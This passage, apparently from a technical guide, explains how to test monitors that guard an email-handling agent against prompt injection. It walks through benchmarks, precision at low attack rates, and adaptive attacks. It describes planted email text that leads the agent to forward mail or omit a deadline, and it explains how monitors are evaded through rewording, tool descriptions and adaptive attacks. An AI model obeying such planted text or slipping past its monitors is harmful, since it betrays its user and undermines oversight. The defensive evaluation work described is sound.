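4. The user, if a question remains that only the user can answer, such as whether a client may know the new date.
5. An audit after sending. It can take longer and use a reviewer to remove false alarms, because it no longer holds up the email.

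The judge's extra second matters little when an agent sends an email, but it could add minutes to a task with hundreds of reversible edits. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests showing users whether they can recover from an action and asking for stronger confirmation when they cannot.

| Pending action | Result |
|---|---|
| Save a draft of the summary | Run it after the first two checks |
| Send the accurate summary to the manager's listed address | Send it without asking |
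| Send the summary to a "new address" for the manager, taken from the stranger's email | Hold it and ask, showing both addresses and who supplied the new one |
| Send the top email to the stranger | Block it without offering approval |
| Tell a client the new date after "deal with my inbox" | Ask, showing the recipient and the date |
| Send the manager a summary that leaves out the missed deadline | Send it, because every check passes |

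If the user refuses a call, the refusal should also apply to other calls that would have the same effect, because agents often look for another way after a denial. The summary with the missing deadline needs a different kind of check, which compares it with the emails and looks for important omissions.

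## Testing a monitor before relying on it

The summary that leaves out the missed deadline passes every check in the proposed order. A test would record this as an error only if its positives, the cases the monitor should flag, include such omissions. Error rates also depend on how rare attacks are, which model runs the agent and who writes the attacks, so developers can't assume that published rates will apply to their own agent.

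### What counts as a positive

Researchers commonly use one of three definitions: the agent took an unsafe action, an attacker achieved a goal, or an untrusted source reached or influenced a sink. The same run can meet one definition but not another.

| What the assistant did | Unsafe action? | Successful attack? | Did the stranger's email shape the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded the top email to the stranger, as the planted text asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
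| Sent the stranger calendar details instead of that email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sent the summary to the wrong client by mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Sent the manager an accurate summary of all three emails | No | No | Yes |
| Left out the missed deadline, as the stranger asked | Debatable | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a monitor flags only the first two runs. If successful attacks count as positives, it has caught one of two and raised one false alarm. If flows from the stranger's email count as positives, it has caught two of four and raised no false alarms.

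*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether an agent obeys planted instructions. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions. Each case starts after the agent has called the right tool, and the agent receives one prepared result containing the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent next calls the harmful tool or, for data theft, retrieves the private data and then sends it. The main scores leave out responses that the researchers could not classify, such as those in the wrong format. Because every case contains a planted instruction, *InjecAgent* can't show how often a monitor would interrupt ordinary work. The perfect precision that Cai and colleagues report for NeuroTaint on *InjecAgent*'s harder version is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in a normal mailbox.

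ToolEmu covers unsafe actions more broadly. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes it as 144 cases in which the user's request is harmless but leaves out details the agent needs. The agent can therefore fail without any attacker, for example by guessing a recipient. Language models simulate the tools and score the results, so the scores can be wrong. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world risks.

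In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used ordinary code to check whether the attacker's goal was met, for example by comparing the mailbox before and after the run. They did not use a model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too. They also report how many tasks the agent completes without attacks and how many it completes correctly under attack. The attack label needs care in the denial-of-service cases, where the attacker wants the agent to fail. Any unfinished user task in these cases counts as a successful attack, even if the agent would have failed anyway.

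A monitor's score can vary widely between benchmarks. The five approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed flagged about 70% of the attacks in both STAC and AgentDojo, but only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge. Many of those records are unsafe because of what a text contains, such as bad advice, but the rules check only the type of action.

Rankings of agent models do not carry over reliably from one safety benchmark to another either. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. They found a W of 0.10. The benchmarks covered different risks, so they may all be accurate, but a good score on one gives no reason to expect a good score on another.

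### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than a real mailbox would. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share, although precision depends on it:

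precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of calls that are harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls that the monitor flags. Half the TaintBench scenarios contained a real flow, so NeuroTaint's recall of 93.5% and false-positive rate of 8% gave a precision of 92%.

Suppose the same two rates applied to 100,000 calls, of which 100 were harmful. NeuroTaint would detect about 94 of the harmful calls and wrongly flag about 8,000 of the other 99,900. About 1.2% of its alarms would be correct, and a person who spent two minutes checking each alarm would need about 270 hours. The table shows how precision would change with the false-positive rate if recall stayed at 93.5%.

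| False-positive rate | False alarms, 100 harmful calls | Precision, 100 harmful calls | Precision, 1,000 harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7,992 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 48.3% | 90.4% |

Nobody knows in advance what share of calls will be harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which addresses a similar problem in detecting deception, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible shares.

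Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on detectors that examine an agent's tool calls after a run. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen hijacked run scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time. With 2% of runs hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct. This share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many harmless runs resembled attacks. AlignmentCheck, Meta's intent judge, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. But with an open model as the judge, only 9.6% of the alarms from its standard decision rule would be correct at the same 2% rate.

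A monitor can raise no false alarms in a test and still raise many in use. If its true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent harmless trials is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so a clean result is compatible with a rate of 1.5%, or roughly 1,500 false alarms in the example above. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless trials without a false alarm. Two hundred rewordings of the Project X request would provide much less evidence than 200 different tasks, because the monitor would tend to treat the rewordings alike.

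### How the agent model changes the score

A monitor can appear less effective when the agent is more resistant to attacks. Cai and colleagues repeated TaintBench with four agent models and found a large drop in recall for both NeuroTaint and their FIDES baseline.

| Agent model | NeuroTaint recall | NeuroTaint precision | FIDES recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.935 | 0.921 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.489 |
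| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.521 | 0.884 | 0.279 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.547 | 0.889 | 0.295 |

The cause lies partly in the labels, which record what each scenario should produce and not what the agent did. If Claude Opus 4.6 ignores the planted text, there is no flow to detect, but the scenario still counts as a miss. Assuming that the monitor flags nothing when no flow occurs,

measured recall = share of intended flows that occurred × recall on those flows.

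NeuroTaint's score of 0.547 could mean that it still detected 93.5% of real flows but Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only about 59% of the intended ones. It could also mean that the agent carried out all of them and NeuroTaint missed 45%. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The FIDES baseline uses different evidence but lost a similar proportion of its recall, which suggests that most of the missing flows never happened. But the Claude models in the canary experiment passed on a page's information without the planted string, so some of the drop in NeuroTaint's score may come from rewording that it failed to recognise.

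A developer can check each run for an actual flow and calculate recall only over the runs that contain one. Recall can still vary with the agent model. Kekatos and colleagues applied the same rules to 22 agent models and detected between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks, depending on the model. Refusals cannot explain that range, because they counted only attacks that had succeeded. The models probably differed in which attacks worked on them and which tools they used.

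The effect of a stronger model on attack success can also reverse over time. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task. By 2026, the Claude models appeared to be stopping many of TaintBench's flows themselves.

Newer models than these four are now available, so a developer should look for results on the model the assistant will use. Recent studies provide only some of these results. Abbasi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge, but the AgentDojo runs they gave it came from agents no newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests newer agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it measures how often attacks succeed, not how well a monitor traces them.

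### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), leading models have saturated the fixed prompt-injection benchmarks since autumn 2025. A monitor tested with one of these models on such a benchmark may therefore be credited with stopping attacks that the agent would have ignored.

If a benchmark's attacks are fixed, a filter can also score well by learning the wording of the planted instructions without learning to recognise attacks in general. Abbasi and colleagues found signs of this. One detector scored an AUROC of 0.996 on AgentDojo when they trained it on AgentDojo, but did no better than chance there when they trained it on another benchmark.

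Unlike a fixed test set, a real attacker can adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attacks adapted to the defence defeated many published protections against prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) confirmed the problem with ten defences and five agent models. With GPT-4o-mini, the classifier PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that model, only the rule-based Progent did the same against adaptive attacks. Adaptive testing can therefore also provide evidence that a defence works, although these attackers learned only whether an attempt had succeeded and did not know which defence they faced.

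A test's result also depends on how it combines its attacks. Suppose a developer tries five attack texts and each gets past the monitor in 10% of cases, so the average success rate is 10%. If no two texts succeed in the same case, an attacker who can try all five succeeds in 50% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues account for this by sometimes counting a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds.

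Moving the same text to a different place can also change the result. Sakib and colleagues put identical planted text either in a tool's result or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was more vulnerable through results was less vulnerable through descriptions. If the Project X assistant uses tools written by outside companies, a test that plants text only in emails would miss attacks through tool descriptions.

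Fixed tests can also be too easy if the user's request is too specific. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, as in "do what the email says", than when the request named the action. A fair test of the email assistant therefore needs requests like "deal with my inbox" as well as the precise request for a summary.

### A test procedure

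A developer could test the Project X monitor in this order:

1. Define a positive and the unit to count, such as one call or one complete run. Label the cases before looking at the monitor's decisions.
2. Collect harmless tasks from ordinary use, including ones that resemble attacks.
3. Set aside some tools, tasks and data sources for the final test, and fix every threshold before using them.
4. Compare the monitor's log with an independent record, such as one from the kernel, to find actions it never checked.
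5. Ask people who know how the monitor works to attack it in a sandbox, using every source an outsider can write to.
6. Test each layer alone and then the full system on the same cases.
7. Run the agent live with and without the monitor, and measure task completion, approval requests and delay.
8. Repeat the tests after every change of model, and after changes to the tools, prompts or rules.

The harmless tasks need to include conversations in which the user can approve the agent's actions. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail assistants, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals and τ-bench has no attack labels, so a developer who wants to test approvals under attack would have to add attacks to conversations like those in τ-bench.

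Testing a monitor on tools held out of its training shows how it will handle new ones, such as a calendar or payment service added to the assistant later. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the ranking of detectors reversed when fewer than about half the test calls used tools that had appeared in training. The detectors that relied on familiar tool names had no useful way to represent new ones. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this, but a test with only familiar tools would not have revealed the problem.

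Reporting results separately for each layer of the monitor shows whether a failure came from a misidentified data source, a poor intent judgement or a missed secret. *ToolSafe* (2026) does part of this. It first tests how well a guard model recognises unsafe tool calls, then places the model in a working agent and measures attacks and completed tasks. The second stage is necessary because a recording cannot show whether a blocked agent would recover, give up or find another route.

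The timing of an alarm matters as much as whether the monitor raises one. In successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, the rules tested by Kekatos and colleagues gave a warning before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and only at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that holds each call until its checks finish could act on both kinds of warning, but one that reads the log a few seconds later might be too late for the second kind. Measurements of delay should cover the slowest calls as well as the average, because the harness needs a rule for what to do when a check times out.

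When the model changes, the developer should run the new agent and replay the old recordings through the monitor. If the monitor performs as before on the recordings but detects fewer attacks in the new runs, the agent's behaviour has changed. The developer has to inspect the new runs to see whether the model refused the attacks or carried them out in a way the monitor missed.
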